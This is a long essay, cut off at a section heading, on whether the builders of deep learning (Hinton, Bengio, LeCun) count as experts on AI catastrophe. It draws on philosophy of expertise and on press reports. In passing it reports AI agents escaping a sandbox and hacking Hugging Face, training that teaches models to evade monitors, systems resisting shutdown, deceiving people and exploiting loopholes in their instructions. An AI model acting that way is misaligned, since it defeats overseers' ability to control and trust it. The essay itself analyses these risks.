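# Whether advancing machine learning capabilities makes someone an expert on AI catastrophe

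## What would make someone an expert on AI catastrophe

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 A.M. Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind almost all of today's AI systems. They now disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades at 10% to 20%, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese news report on one of his interviews. Bengio warns that AI systems are already good enough at hacking and persuasion to act against human interests in seriously harmful ways, as 董 reports in *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he is not at all worried about AI wiping out humanity.

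Making AI systems more capable and judging how AI will turn out are different skills. People who want to support one of these verdicts tend to cite the prize, reasoning that someone who helped invent the technology should know better than most of us what it will do. That may be right, but it treats the two skills as one, and it doesn't explain why the same credential is used to support both 20% and zero.

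### What the laureates built

In conventional computing a programmer spells out every step, whereas in deep learning an algorithm extracts patterns from a large set of examples. Given photographs with labels such as "cat", it extracts the patterns that link the pixels to the label. ACM (2019) describes the artificial neural network that learns these patterns as layers of simple computing elements that influence one another through weighted connections. The weights are numbers, and changing them changes what the network computes, so the researcher's problem is to find an algorithm that arrives at good weights.

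Hinton's best-known contribution is to that problem. In 1986, he published a paper with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams on backpropagation, an algorithm that, according to Communications of the ACM, calculates the error at the network's output and sends it backward toward the input. The computer can then adjust each weight in the direction that reduces the error. The paper showed that a network trained this way develops its own internal representations of the data. For example, if detecting whiskers reduces the error in identifying cats, some units in the middle layers will come to respond to whiskers without anyone programming them to. Most neural networks still learn by backpropagation. In 2012, Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever almost halved the error rate in ImageNet, a prominent competition in recognising objects in pictures, and much of the field changed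 direction as a result.

A 2000 paper of Bengio's introduced the idea of representing each word as a long list of numbers that the network learns, so that words with similar meanings get similar lists. What the network learns about "dog" then partly applies to "puppy". His group later introduced a form of attention, a mechanism that lets a network give more weight to the parts of its input that matter most for each piece of output. Attention led to breakthroughs in machine translation, and today's chatbots depend on both ideas. ACM also credits Bengio, with Ian Goodfellow, for generative adversarial networks, which create original images.

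LeCun developed convolutional neural networks in the 1980s. Such a network learns one edge detector and applies it everywhere in an image, which is far more efficient than learning a separate detector for every spot. He was the first to train one on images of handwritten digits, and the design has since become standard in computer vision, including in self-driving cars and the analysis of medical scans. He also found ways to make backpropagation faster.

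Every technical achievement on ACM's list is *capabilities research*, work that makes AI systems able to do more things or do them better. A *builder* is someone whose research or engineering has had that effect. *Safety research* is work on making AI systems behave as intended and stay under human control. One person can do both kinds of research, and a single result can serve both. The closest the announcement comes to safety is a line in LeCun's biography saying he co-founded the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and nonprofits that studies AI's consequences for society.

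### Croce's account of an expert

Philosophers have not settled what an expert is. Quast (2016), in *Expertise*, repeats the complaint that there are nearly as many definitions as there are researchers on the subject, then proposes his own, on which expertise is a kind of service relation between an expert and a client. The definition most favorable to people who advance machine learning comes from Michel Croce (2019), who argues in *On What It Takes to Be an Expert* that the ability to move a field forward makes someone an expert in it. If Croce is right, a Turing Award looks like about the best evidence of expertise someone could have.

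His argument relies on the work of Alvin Goldman, whose definitions most of this literature either adopts or attacks. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) proposed that experts in a domain have more true beliefs about it, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. He added that this is not enough, since most people may know very little about the domain. An expert also needs a substantial body of true beliefs and the skill to use them in answering new questions. In later work, Goldman defined an expert by the ability to help others, especially laypeople, solve problems or carry out tasks in the domain that they could not manage on their own. True beliefs equip the expert to provide this help.

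Croce agrees with Goldman that a definition should start from what experts are for, but disagrees about what that is. He criticizes each part of Goldman's definition in turn.

Expertise on a subject does not require having fewer false beliefs about it than other people do. A herbalist who refuses to form any opinion about an experimental cancer drug has no false beliefs about it, but the oncologists testing it probably have several, because people who work at the edge of a subject make mistakes. Patients would still do better to ask the oncologists about the drug.

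That leaves having more true beliefs than most people. Croce imagines Denny, a ski instructor with a remarkable memory, whose brother has to sit a licensing exam in physiology. The exam's 100 multiple-choice questions will be drawn from a published pool of 10,000, so Denny memorises the whole pool with its answers and feeds his brother the right ones. His brother passes. Denny now has more true beliefs about physiology than almost anyone, and he has helped a layperson. He meets both of Goldman's later conditions. Yet he is plainly no physiologist, and he could not answer a question from outside the pool. Adding questions about the subject's methods to the pool would not change this, since Denny could recite the answers without being able to use the methods.

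Croce says Denny lacks understanding, which is a grasp of how the facts in a domain relate to each other. A person's understanding is broader when they can fit a fact into a larger body of facts, and deeper when they see more of the connections among those facts. It also includes a sense of which facts matter. So Croce replaces "more true beliefs than most people" with "better understanding than most people".

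Croce then turns to service, which he finds too easy to provide to make someone an expert. A grandmother with a hazy idea of how fish breathe can improve her grandson's understanding of it, and someone who has just finished a first course in Portuguese can teach a friend a few phrases, but neither is an expert. Real experts may also fail to provide service. Croce imagines a chemist who publishes discoveries but has no social skills, avoids people, and could not explain her work to a layperson. Her discoveries still seem to be enough to make her an expert in chemistry.

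From these cases Croce concludes that an expert in D is someone with the capacity to "contribute to the epistemic progress" of D, meaning to offer true answers to questions still under dispute there. This requires understanding D better than most people do, plus research abilities such as thoroughness, perseverance, creativity, open-mindedness and intellectual courage. He includes these abilities because understanding alone isn't enough. A scholar who suffers brain damage in a car crash might remember everything she knew but never again be able to add to it.

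The laureates fit Croce's account well, with its stress on perseverance and courage. According to ACM, by the early 2000s they were among a small group of researchers still committed to neural networks, and their attempts to revive interest in the approach at first met with scepticism. A novice who went by how many researchers agreed with them would have sided against them. On Croce's account, they were experts in 2003 as well as in 2019, which seems a point in its favour.

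### Objections, and the one that matters here

Several philosophers think Croce's standard is too strict. Eder and Brössel, in the handbook entry *Experts*, point out that most doctors, engineers and architects use science without contributing to it, and it would be odd to say that none of them is an expert. Grundmann, in a separate work also titled *Experts*, adds the examples of a logician who writes all his proofs in a private notation that no colleague can read, and a wine connoisseur, whose domain is not a science.

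These are decent objections, and we can accept them here. They show that a person can be an expert without advancing a field, but the argument from the Turing Award depends only on the claim that a person who can advance a field is an expert in it.

Grundmann also attacks the converse, noting that mathematicians have helped biology, psychology and economics make enormous progress without being experts in any of them. Croce can reply that he also requires experts to understand the domain better than most people do, and a mathematician who knows no biology fails that test. But he would then be conceding that contributing to a field's progress isn't enough to show expertise, and that one has to check separately whether the person understands the field. Much the same applies to AI safety. Nobody could do safety research on neural networks if nobody had worked out how to train them, so in one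 sense Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have contributed more to safety research than anyone else alive, but it doesn't follow that they understand it.

"Epistemic" means "to do with knowledge", but a builder's immediate product is a system that does more than the last one, sometimes achieved by trying things until one works. Croce explicitly leaves practical know-how aside. Goldman does much the same, though he admits that the boundary between skill and knowledge is not sharp. Excluding know-how hardly affects the laureates, since ACM honoured them for conceptual breakthroughs as well as engineering ones. It could affect an engineer whose main achievement is getting a very large network to train without crashing.

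### An expert in what?

Croce defines expertise relative to a domain, D. His own examples cause no trouble because everyone knows roughly what a domain like chemistry covers. With AI, whether the laureates are experts on catastrophe depends on how D is defined. If D is simply "AI", the question of catastrophe falls within it, and the laureates' opinions about catastrophe are expert opinions. If "how neural networks learn" and "whether AI will cause a catastrophe" are separate domains, the award establishes expertise only in the first, and anyone claiming expertise in the second has to establish it some other way.

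The philosophers agree on few points about expertise, but one is that it is always expertise in something. Grundmann lists this among the uncontroversial features of experts, and Eder and Brössel observe that people are often experts in one domain and not in another. The same issue came up in a heated public dispute between Hinton and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. Huang complained that Hinton's percentages rested on neither science nor research, and that a number does not become scientific because a scientist says it. Hinton replied, 凤凰网 reports, that he was not making a prediction, only conveying that something extremely serious has a real chance of happening. Huang sells the chips that AI companies use, which is a reason to discount his confidence that the number is wrong, but his point about scientists is still sound. Whether it applies to Hinton depends on where the boundary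 between domains lies.

Domains of expertise can be drawn too narrowly. In *Objective Expertise and Functionalist Constraints*, a reply to Quast, Croce (2019) mocks a view on which a man who can fix his daughter's drain would count as an expert in "repairing leaky drain pipes at the Quasts' place". If domains are that small, everyone is an expert in something, and the word stops being useful. A defender of the laureates could argue that "AI catastrophe" may also be an artificially small domain, invented to disqualify builders who say inconvenient things, and that the sensible domain is AI as a whole.

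One way to settle the matter is to apply Croce's test to both subjects, asking whether the understanding and research abilities that produce progress on one would also produce progress on the other. Goldman's notion of a field's *primary questions*, the principal questions that interest its researchers, helps in applying the test. According to ACM, the challenge for deep learning researchers has been to develop algorithms that adjust a network's weights to capture the patterns in the data. A researcher can meet that challenge brilliantly, as these three did, without considering whether a government would shut down a dangerous system in time.

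*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many of them were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe.) People can therefore become skilled in machine learning without learning those concepts, though the survey doesn't show that the concepts are sound or that machine learning skill is no help in assessing them.

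The laureates' disagreement is itself some evidence on the point. Goldman distinguishes a strong sense of "expert", which requires knowing the true answers to a field's primary questions, from a weak sense, which requires only thorough knowledge of the evidence and of what prominent people in the field make of it. If two people hold strongly divergent views on a primary question and one of them is largely wrong, the one who is wrong is not an expert in the strong sense. On backpropagation all three laureates pass. On extinction, Hinton and LeCun can hardly both pass, unless the true risk sits in some awkward spot between their answers, in which case perhaps neither does. So for at least one of them, strong expertise about neural networks has not brought strong expertise about catastrophe with it. (Finding out which one is harder than it sounds. If humanity is still around in 2060, that will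 be consistent with a 10% risk and with no risk at all.)

There may also be no experts of the strong kind on AI catastrophe. Under Goldman's minimum standard, the best-informed person on a subject may still not be an expert. Grundmann's example is Franz Gall, the founder of phrenology, who knew more than anyone about reading character from the shape of the skull but was never an expert in it, because nobody can competently judge character that way. Forecasting an unprecedented event is surely more respectable than phrenology, but someone could still know more about AI catastrophe than everyone else without knowing enough to deserve trust.

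Expertise is also relative to time. Grundmann gives the example of Ptolemy, who was an expert astronomer in his own day but would know less than a schoolchild if he were transplanted to the present. Most of the achievements in ACM's list date from between 1983 and 2012, and the systems that people now worry about are much newer. The award establishes what the laureates could do by 2019, but not whether each of them has kept up since, and the answer may differ among the three.

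### Five questions inside one

An *AI catastrophe* is human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control over the future, caused by AI. This definition is deliberately strict, and permanence is the important part of it. In 2026, a group of AI agents broke out of a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing, and hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The incident was alarming but nowhere near a catastrophe in this sense, because people could investigate it and fix the vulnerabilities.

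Whether an AI catastrophe will happen is too large a question to have a single set of experts. It includes at least five smaller questions that require rather different kinds of evidence.

**How capable will AI become, and when?** It matters, for example, whether abilities far beyond ours will appear suddenly or accumulate over years in one field after another. LeCun said in Seoul in October 2026 that they would accumulate, and that present systems are not smart enough to control humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

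**What aims will training give an AI system?** Developers train a system to complete tasks, and it can't complete a task if someone switches it off halfway through. Does training leave the system ready to stop when told, or does it also instil a tendency to avoid being stopped? In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), Hinton describes his fear that an AI could derive subgoals like this for itself and come to want people out of the way, without any human villain.

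**Will safety methods work?** If a company penalises its model each time a monitor catches it cheating, the model might learn either to stop cheating or to avoid getting caught. 董 reports that Bengio suspects current practice rewards avoiding getting caught. The same article quotes Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, who blames the summer's attacks by runaway models on weak containment and denies that the models had any inner drive toward autonomy. His explanation addresses both this question and the previous one, which shows how easily people can draw lessons about different things from a single incident.

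Judging the risk of AI catastrophe requires predicting how people and institutions will act. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development, some members of Congress from both parties were pushing bills to limit AI, and President Trump came out strongly against regulation. Who prevails may matter as much as any property of the models. How a company responds if it finds a warning sign in its best system a week before a rival's launch may matter as much too.

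**Would the outcome be a catastrophe?** Over a century or two, AI systems might take over all the important decisions without violence, while the human population dwindles in comfort. Some people would call that the worst thing that could happen, and others would call it a natural succession. Hinton has said he is willing to be selfish and choose humans when the interests of both people and AI systems are at stake. Many would agree with him, but no experiment on a neural network could show that he is right.

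The five answers have to combine into one verdict. Very crudely, each question can be treated as a step that has to go badly for a catastrophe to occur. Someone who gives each step a 70% chance of going badly, given that the earlier ones have, arrives at a total of 0.7^5, or about 17%, which is within Hinton's range. If the same person became nearly certain that one step would go well, and gave it a 1% chance of going badly, the total would drop to about 0.24%, even with the other four estimates unchanged.

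Real risks are less tidy than this. A person could order a capable system to do terrible things, in which case the system's own aims would hardly matter, and a strict government might keep a company from ever relying on a safety method that doesn't work. But even the crude version shows that a very low estimate can rest on confidence about a single question, while an estimate of 10% or 20% requires a view on all five. The value of either estimate depends on whether the person giving it knows about the questions it rests on.

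## Geoffrey Hinton: a change of mind that began in his own research

On 2 May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, then 75, appeared on the front page of the *New York Times* to announce that he was leaving Google and to warn that AI threatened humanity's existence, as Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* recounts. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that he cited his age and a change of mind about digital intelligence as reasons for leaving. TIME adds that he wanted to speak freely about the dangers. He said he didn't think Google had done anything wrong.

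Hinton traces his change of mind to the research he was doing at Google. He is a good first case because we can check how much of his warning that research supports.

### What he believed before

On a panel at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines in October 2023, Hinton said that for 50 years he had thought making an AI system a bit more like the brain would make it work a bit better (transcript in CBMM, 2023). On that view, the brain is the standard, and artificial networks are crude copies that fall far short of it.

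Hinton used to think full AI was a very long way off. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes a conversation at the Royal Society in London between Hinton and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had written a book about the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. Hinton expected full AI "no sooner than 2070". He was still gloomy about it, because he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. Asked why he did the research, he said the prospect of discovery was too sweet.

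The reporter then asked whether people could control such a system. Hinton replied that less intelligent things do not have a good track record of controlling more intelligent ones, and the only exception he offered was a baby controlling its mother. So he already held much of his present view in 2015, but he thought the problem was at least 55 years away.

### Computers that die

In his last years at Google, Hinton was trying to run neural networks on less electricity. A digital computer stores each of a network's weights as a number and does exact arithmetic on it, which takes a lot of power and very precisely made chips. An analog chip could instead store each weight as a component's conductance, which is how easily current flows through it. The current equals the voltage times the conductance, so the component does the multiplication using almost no energy. In the *New Yorker* profile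 by Joshua Rothman that Scanlan annotated, Hinton says power use could drop from a megawatt to thirty watts.

No two analog chips are quite alike, which is a problem for backpropagation. Sending the error backward requires an accurate model of what the network has just computed, and nobody has such a model for a chip whose quirks are unknown. Hinton's December 2022 paper *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* proposes replacing the backward pass with a second forward pass. The network first processes real data, such as an image of a 7 with the label "7", and then false data, such as the same image with the label "3". Each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to the real data and weakly to the false data, which doesn't require an exact model of the other layers.

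A network trained like this has learned to use the quirks of one particular chip, so its weights would be useless on another. When the chip fails, the knowledge is lost, which is why Hinton called the approach "mortal" computing. The only way to save the knowledge is to train a newer chip to produce the same outputs as the older one. Hinton had devised a version of this process, called distillation, to transfer what a large network knows to a small one. In his abstract for a talk he gave in Cambridge three weeks after leaving Google, in CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), he describes such education as "slow and painful".

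### What digital copies can do

Working on machines that could not share their weights made Hinton appreciate the ones that can. Suppose a company puts the same digital network on 1,000 computers. Every copy has identical weights, w. Each copy reads a different part of the internet and works out how it would like to change its weights to absorb what it has read. Call these changes d1, d2 and so on up to d1000. The copies then average them, and all of them adopt the same new weights:

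new w = w + (d1 + d2 + … + d1000) / 1000

Each copy has now learned from what all 1,000 have read, and the copies are still identical, so they can repeat the process. Averaging works only because a given weight has the same function in every copy. The connections in two brains don't correspond in this way, so averaging their strengths would ruin both brains.

People have to share what they know through language. In an interview answer reproduced on a page of notes titled *Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton says that a sentence carries a few hundred bits at most, whereas copies of a network with a trillion weights share something like a trillion bits every time they average. At 300 bits per sentence, a trillion bits is about 3.3 billion sentences. He concludes that digital models are billions of times better than us at sharing information, and adds, "That got me scared."

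The figure overstates the machines' advantage, because it compares the size of the message with the size of the sentence and ignores how much of the message is new information. An update cannot contain more new information than the text it was computed from. If each of the 1,000 copies reads 500 sentences before averaging, each can contribute at most 150,000 bits of new information, even though it sends out a trillion numbers. Together, the copies have then learned from 500,000 sentences. That is still an enormous advantage, since a person reading one sentence every five seconds would need about a month without sleep to read what every copy learns from in one round, and a training run has many rounds.

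Hinton has also said that whenever one model learns anything, all the others know it. This is true of copies in training, but developers have generally trained a model once and then released it. After release, what one copy picks up in a conversation with a user does not reach the others unless the developer later trains on it. Rothman points out that a brain, by contrast, learns continuously.

Hinton's other comparison concerns how much knowledge a network stores per connection. Hogg (2023) reports his estimate that a person has about 100 trillion connections and the biggest chatbots of the time had 1 trillion. Hinton told the conference Brown covered that these models nevertheless know a thousand times as much as a person. Taken literally, that's 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection. The ratio is rough, since there is no good way to measure what a person knows, and much of the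 brain handles things like balance and digestion. But the comparison led Hinton to think that backpropagation might be a better learning procedure than the brain's.

People had long argued the opposite, on the grounds that a student can learn from a few examples while a network needs thousands. On the MIT panel, Hinton said this argument compared a student who already knew a great deal with a network that knew nothing. When a student and a large language model that has already absorbed most of the internet learn the same new task, the gap mostly goes away.

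He came to believe that digital intelligence is probably a better form of intelligence than ours, one that could not evolve because it uses too much energy. The more cautious conclusion in the Cambridge abstract is that large-scale digital computation is "probably far better at acquiring knowledge" and may soon be much more intelligent than us.

The first half of that claim is well supported, and Hinton is about as qualified to judge it as anyone, because he has spent his career comparing learning procedures. The step from acquiring knowledge to being intelligent is more debatable, though he argues that a system can't become really good at predicting the next word of a text without understanding the text.

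The claim that machines will overtake us soon needs other evidence. Digital computers could already copy and average weights in 1986, when Hinton published on backpropagation, so that ability isn't evidence of whether it will happen in 2030 or 2130. Watching the models work seems to have changed his estimate of the date. Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* reports that PaLM, a Google language model, could explain to him why a joke was funny, and he counts this as a turning point alongside the insight about sharing. He tried a joke of his own on ChatGPT, an email that read "Fox News is an oxy moron". When he pointed out the space, ChatGPT explained that he was comparing the channel to OxyContin, an addictive drug. This is sensible evidence, but people without Hinton's research expertise could gather it too.

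### What the research does not supply

Weight sharing is evidence about how capable AI will become, but not about what aims AI systems will have, whether safety methods will work, or how governments and companies will behave. Hinton relies on other premises to get from "smarter than us" to "might wipe us out".

One is the claim about control that he had already made in 2015, seven years before the forward-forward paper. It draws on nature and family life, and people can fairly question how well it applies to AI. A baby doesn't design its mother, but developers choose the data an AI system learns from, decide what to reward, and can run it thousands of times in a test environment before releasing it. These measures may not be enough to control something much cleverer than the developers, but the lack of examples in nature doesn't settle the question, because nature has no examples of such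 an attempt either.

His other premise is that a useful system must be able to set itself subgoals, and will quickly find that getting more control helps with almost any goal it has. Philosophers call this *instrumental convergence*: systems with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and avoiding shutdown. Bostrom's book, which came out before Hinton met him at the Royal Society, makes the same case in detail. The argument may well be right, but anyone can assess it, and Hinton's experiments with networks neither produced nor tested it.

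Hinton's probability estimates have even less support. In March 2023, he would tell CBS News only that AI wiping out humanity was "not inconceivable", according to Smithsonian magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*. By early May he would go further. *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023) reports that he was reluctant to give a number but eventually offered 50% as an expression of ignorance. In a later interview, covered by Fortune, he said that the chance of AI taking control was very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%, and that pretty much all the experts could agree on that, though LeCun, who does not share the worry, presumably disagrees. Hinton now gives a figure of 10% to 20%.

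Hinton uses both figures, the 50% and the 10% to 20%, to say that the danger is real and that he can't measure it. The 50% meant that he had no idea, and when Jensen Huang criticised his percentages, Hinton replied that he was not making a prediction. The figures therefore don't show a risk that rose sharply and then fell by more than half. His reasons are the premises about control and subgoals, and neither of them yields a percentage. Anyone who puts his 10% to 20% into a calculation as though it were a measurement is treating it as more exact than he does.

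More recently he has proposed a remedy based on the one exception he allowed in 2015. He reasons that a mother lets her baby control her because evolution built her to care about it, so developers should try to build AI systems that care about people in the same way. TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* reports an extension of the idea, in which human oversight would not be enough to control an "AI mother" that went rogue, and other AI mothers would be needed.

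So far this is only an aim. Hinton has designed several learning algorithms, but he has not offered one that produces maternal care, or a test that would tell care from a good imitation of it. His own argument about copies also makes the extension harder. If the AI mothers are copies of one model, they have the same weights, and whatever turned one of them against people may well turn the others. Someone would have to make sure that the guardians were different models, trained differently.

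### Two bets, and how they turned out

People who trust Hinton's warning often point out, correctly, that he has been right before when nearly everyone disagreed with him. In an oral history from the University of Edinburgh, he recalls that Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a founder of the AI centre there, gave up on neural networks at about the time Hinton arrived. Most AI researchers in the 1970s were writing down facts and rules by hand. Hinton told Rothman that his confidence wasn't really faith. He said it was "completely obvious" that the approach could work, because brains learn with neurons, so networks of neurons must be able to learn complicated things.

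That was a good argument, and it was correct, but it shows only what is possible, not when it will happen. Hinton thought he was contributing to a project that might succeed a century later. In the early 1970s, James Lighthill had advised the British government that AI had no plausible chance of success. Hinton told Rothman that Lighthill was right if you assumed, as everybody did, that computers might get a thousand times faster but not a billion times. Even within his own speciality, Hinton sometimes expected too little. When Bengio used one of Hinton's designs to recognise spoken syllables for his master's thesis, Hinton, an external reviewer, wrote something like "This should not work", but it worked better than he expected.

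We hear about bets like Hinton's because they succeeded. A researcher who spent 40 years on an unpopular idea that failed would not have won a prize, and no reporter would ask him about extinction. Persistence against the majority looks like foresight once the idea has succeeded, and it's hard to know how many equally stubborn people were wrong. Hinton's earlier bet also had the brain as proof that neural networks could work. Nobody has seen anything much more intelligent than a person, so his case now has to rest on the argument about weight sharing.

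Hinton's other famous forecast was much less accurate. In 2016, at a machine learning conference in Toronto, he said that people should stop training radiologists, whom he compared to the cartoon coyote that has run off the cliff but hasn't looked down yet. He again said it was "completely obvious", this time that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most.

The ten years have now passed, and Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, cites the economist Christoph Herpfer, who says the number of active radiologists in the US has grown by about 10% over the decade and that there is a huge shortage of them. In May 2026, employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days. The average salary rose 9% in 2025, to $571,000. Radiologists take many years to train, so the shortage would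 now be considerably worse if medical schools had followed Hinton's advice.

*Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) lists AI systems used in radiology that detect abnormalities, measure tumours, prioritise urgent scans and sometimes draft a preliminary interpretation. In *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists*, Dans (2026) cites a *Knowable Magazine* article for the claim that practically all radiologists use AI every day. He thinks Hinton was right about the technology but misunderstood the job. In 2025 Hinton said that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that radiologists would work alongside AI.

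That defence is partly fair. As a forecast about software that reads scans, "better within ten years" was at worst somewhat early. But "stop training radiologists" was advice about a profession, and it depended on several things besides how accurately a network reads scans. Radiologists also consult with other doctors, monitor patients and carry out procedures. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. It is unclear who would be liable if a machine missed a tumour. An ageing population also needed more scans, so radiologists whom AI made faster still had plenty of work.

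So Hinton was broadly right about what networks would learn to do, with large errors in timing, and wrong about how hospitals, insurers and patients would respond. Two forecasts are a small sample, but the distinction matters because his warning about catastrophe requires judging both what AI will be able to do and how institutions will respond. He declined to sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development because he thought China would not stop for six months. He also told Brown's conference that competition between companies and between countries makes further development inevitable. These are forecasts about institutions, and his research gives him no advantage over a well-read diplomat in making them.

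I don't think the radiology mistake shows that his estimate of the risk is too high, even though rules and habits kept people in charge long after he expected machines to take over. Medicare's payment rule already existed, and it gave hospitals a strong financial reason to keep a doctor involved. An AI company deciding whether to train a more powerful model has no comparable payer to satisfy, and a competitor may be about to train one first.

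### Toronto, November 2026

Hinton now hosts an annual lecture series on AI safety in Toronto. At the second one, which the AI Safety Foundation held from 9 to 11 November 2026, he said that he and his colleagues had worked throughout their careers on the assumption that networks more intelligent than people would be a good thing. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, calls this a sobering admission. The admission is a little hard to reconcile with what he told Bostrom in 2015, when he already expected governments to misuse AI and doubted that anyone could control it. Perhaps the danger didn't feel like part of his working assumptions because he placed it after 2070.

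He also said that superintelligence is closer than he had ever believed and that we don't know how to keep it under control. He compared a person supervising such a system to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult, except that the difference in intelligence could be much greater. He said the central difficulty is that being intelligent and wanting what we want are very different things. That week's lecturer, Paul Christiano, who has worked directly on training AI systems' aims, gave the example of an AI system actually deceiving people to get its way.

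## Yoshua Bengio: a builder who took up safety research

Yoshua Bengio changed his mind about AI catastrophe at about the same time as Hinton, over the winter and spring of 2023. Hinton was 75 and leaving Google, while Bengio was still running research in Montreal. Over the next two years, Bengio turned from making AI more capable to making it safe. His case, unlike Hinton's, raises the question of whether a builder becomes a better judge of catastrophe by working on how to prevent it.

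### Looking the other way

Bengio had already thought a good deal about AI's effects on society. He started discussions that led to the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017 and 2018, and from 2020 to 2022 he led an international working group on responsible AI. He wanted rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he also recalls evaluating a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book about keeping control of machines more capable than people. Bengio understood the case for worrying about extinction but still believed that AI research was on a good path.

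Some of his reasons were ones most of his colleagues shared. Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, and the systems in his lab were so incompetent that it was hard to feel threatened by them. He also assumed that human-level AI would work very differently from current methods, in which case nobody could design safety mechanisms for it yet.

The other reason was attachment to the work. He had built his career and identity around doing something useful for humanity, and he thinks people in that position dismiss the idea that they are contributing to something destructive. In 2023 he described himself as "somehow looking the other way". He is harsher on himself in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter from October 2026, where he says he fell into motivated reasoning and believed what he needed to in order to keep doing work he loved.

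This explains how a builder can underrate a risk, and it probably applies to some of his colleagues. It doesn't show that the risk is large, since people can also dismiss a false claim for bad reasons. Attachment can also lead someone to overrate a risk. Bengio has now founded an organisation to prevent the loss of control of AI, so his career and identity are also tied to the belief that the danger is real. He says in the 2023 essay that biases are most likely still affecting his thinking.

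### What changed in 2023

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. He had spent years trying to give neural networks the slow, deliberate reasoning that psychologists call system 2, and he had argued in his papers that current designs lacked some of the ingredients. GPT-4 was visibly better at reasoning, and he thought its developers had probably changed little except the computing power and data. He had also been working for over two years on an approach that might close the rest of the gap. So he shortened his estimate from "decades to centuries" to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. TIME reports that it took him all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

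Bengio's own research bears most directly on this estimate. He had a good idea of what was missing and grounds for thinking that someone would soon supply it. But ChatGPT's abilities had taken him completely by surprise. Although he was one of the leading experts on neural networks, he had been wrong by decades about what a bigger one would do.

Bengio relies on Hinton for his view of what happens after AI reaches human level. He cites Hinton's Cambridge talk for the argument about weight sharing, and he thanks Hinton for comments on his first long essay about the danger. People who cite Hinton and Bengio, two of the three laureates, as independent witnesses therefore count at least one argument twice.

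Bengio quickly went public with his concerns. He was the first signatory of the open letter calling for a six-month pause, and at the end of May 2023 he signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as Fortune reported at the time. He published the essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise* between the two, on 22 May.

Bengio's argument starts from two hypotheses. The first is that machines can have human-level intelligence, because brains are biological machines. The second is that a computer that could learn as well as a person would soon surpass people, because it can copy itself, pool what the copies learn and read the whole internet. Developers already know how to train systems to pursue goals. Bengio concludes that someone could build a superintelligent system with goals of its own, and that it could do catastrophic harm unless those goals reliably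 included human well-being. He presents this only as a possibility, but adds that if the method became public, a single genocidal person might be enough to bring it about.

The hardest step is to show that developers can't simply give the system good goals, and for this Bengio appeals to more than two decades of work by AI safety researchers. He changed his mind because of the chatbots' performance, together with arguments that mostly came from other people. His own safety research came later, so it cannot have produced his verdict. His experience as a builder doesn't explain the verdict by itself, since he already had most of that experience in 2021, when he wasn't worried.

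### Acting without a number

Bengio published *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* in July 2024. By then he had debated his friend Yann LeCun many times and had spent seven months chairing what became the International AI Safety Report. The report is a review of the evidence on AI risks by more than 70 experts, with a panel from 30 countries, the EU and the UN.

One argument Bengio answers is that companies will design well-behaved AI because it's in their interest. Suppose a company gives a system a main goal, G, and an instruction in ordinary language, S, about what it must not do. If the system can easily achieve G while respecting every reasonable reading of S, there is no conflict. If it can't, a capable system will tend to find a reading of S that permits G, much as a company's lawyers find a reading of the tax code that permits a lower bill. A more capable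 system will find more such readings. Legislators can close a loophole once they notice it, but Bengio doubts that people would get many chances to correct a superintelligent system.

Much of the rest of the essay is about the burden of proof. Bengio doesn't offer his own probability of extinction, and he says nobody has a quantitative model that could yield one. He thinks people who say there's nothing to worry about should have to provide very strong evidence, whereas a plausible danger is enough to justify precautions. In the 2023 essay he illustrates this with two physicists considering in 1939 whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Enrico Fermi put the chance at 10% and thought the conservative response was to play it down, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen.

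Szilard's rule is sensible when the stakes are this high, but people don't learn it by training neural networks. Someone could accept everything Bengio says about AI and still object that delay also harms people, such as those who die waiting for a cure. Bengio replies that it's better to cure cancer a bit later than to risk everyone's life, which is an ethical judgment. He seems to know that the question extends beyond his field. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, also from 2023, he writes that answering it requires a background in several fields, not just AI.

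### Why training might produce unwanted aims

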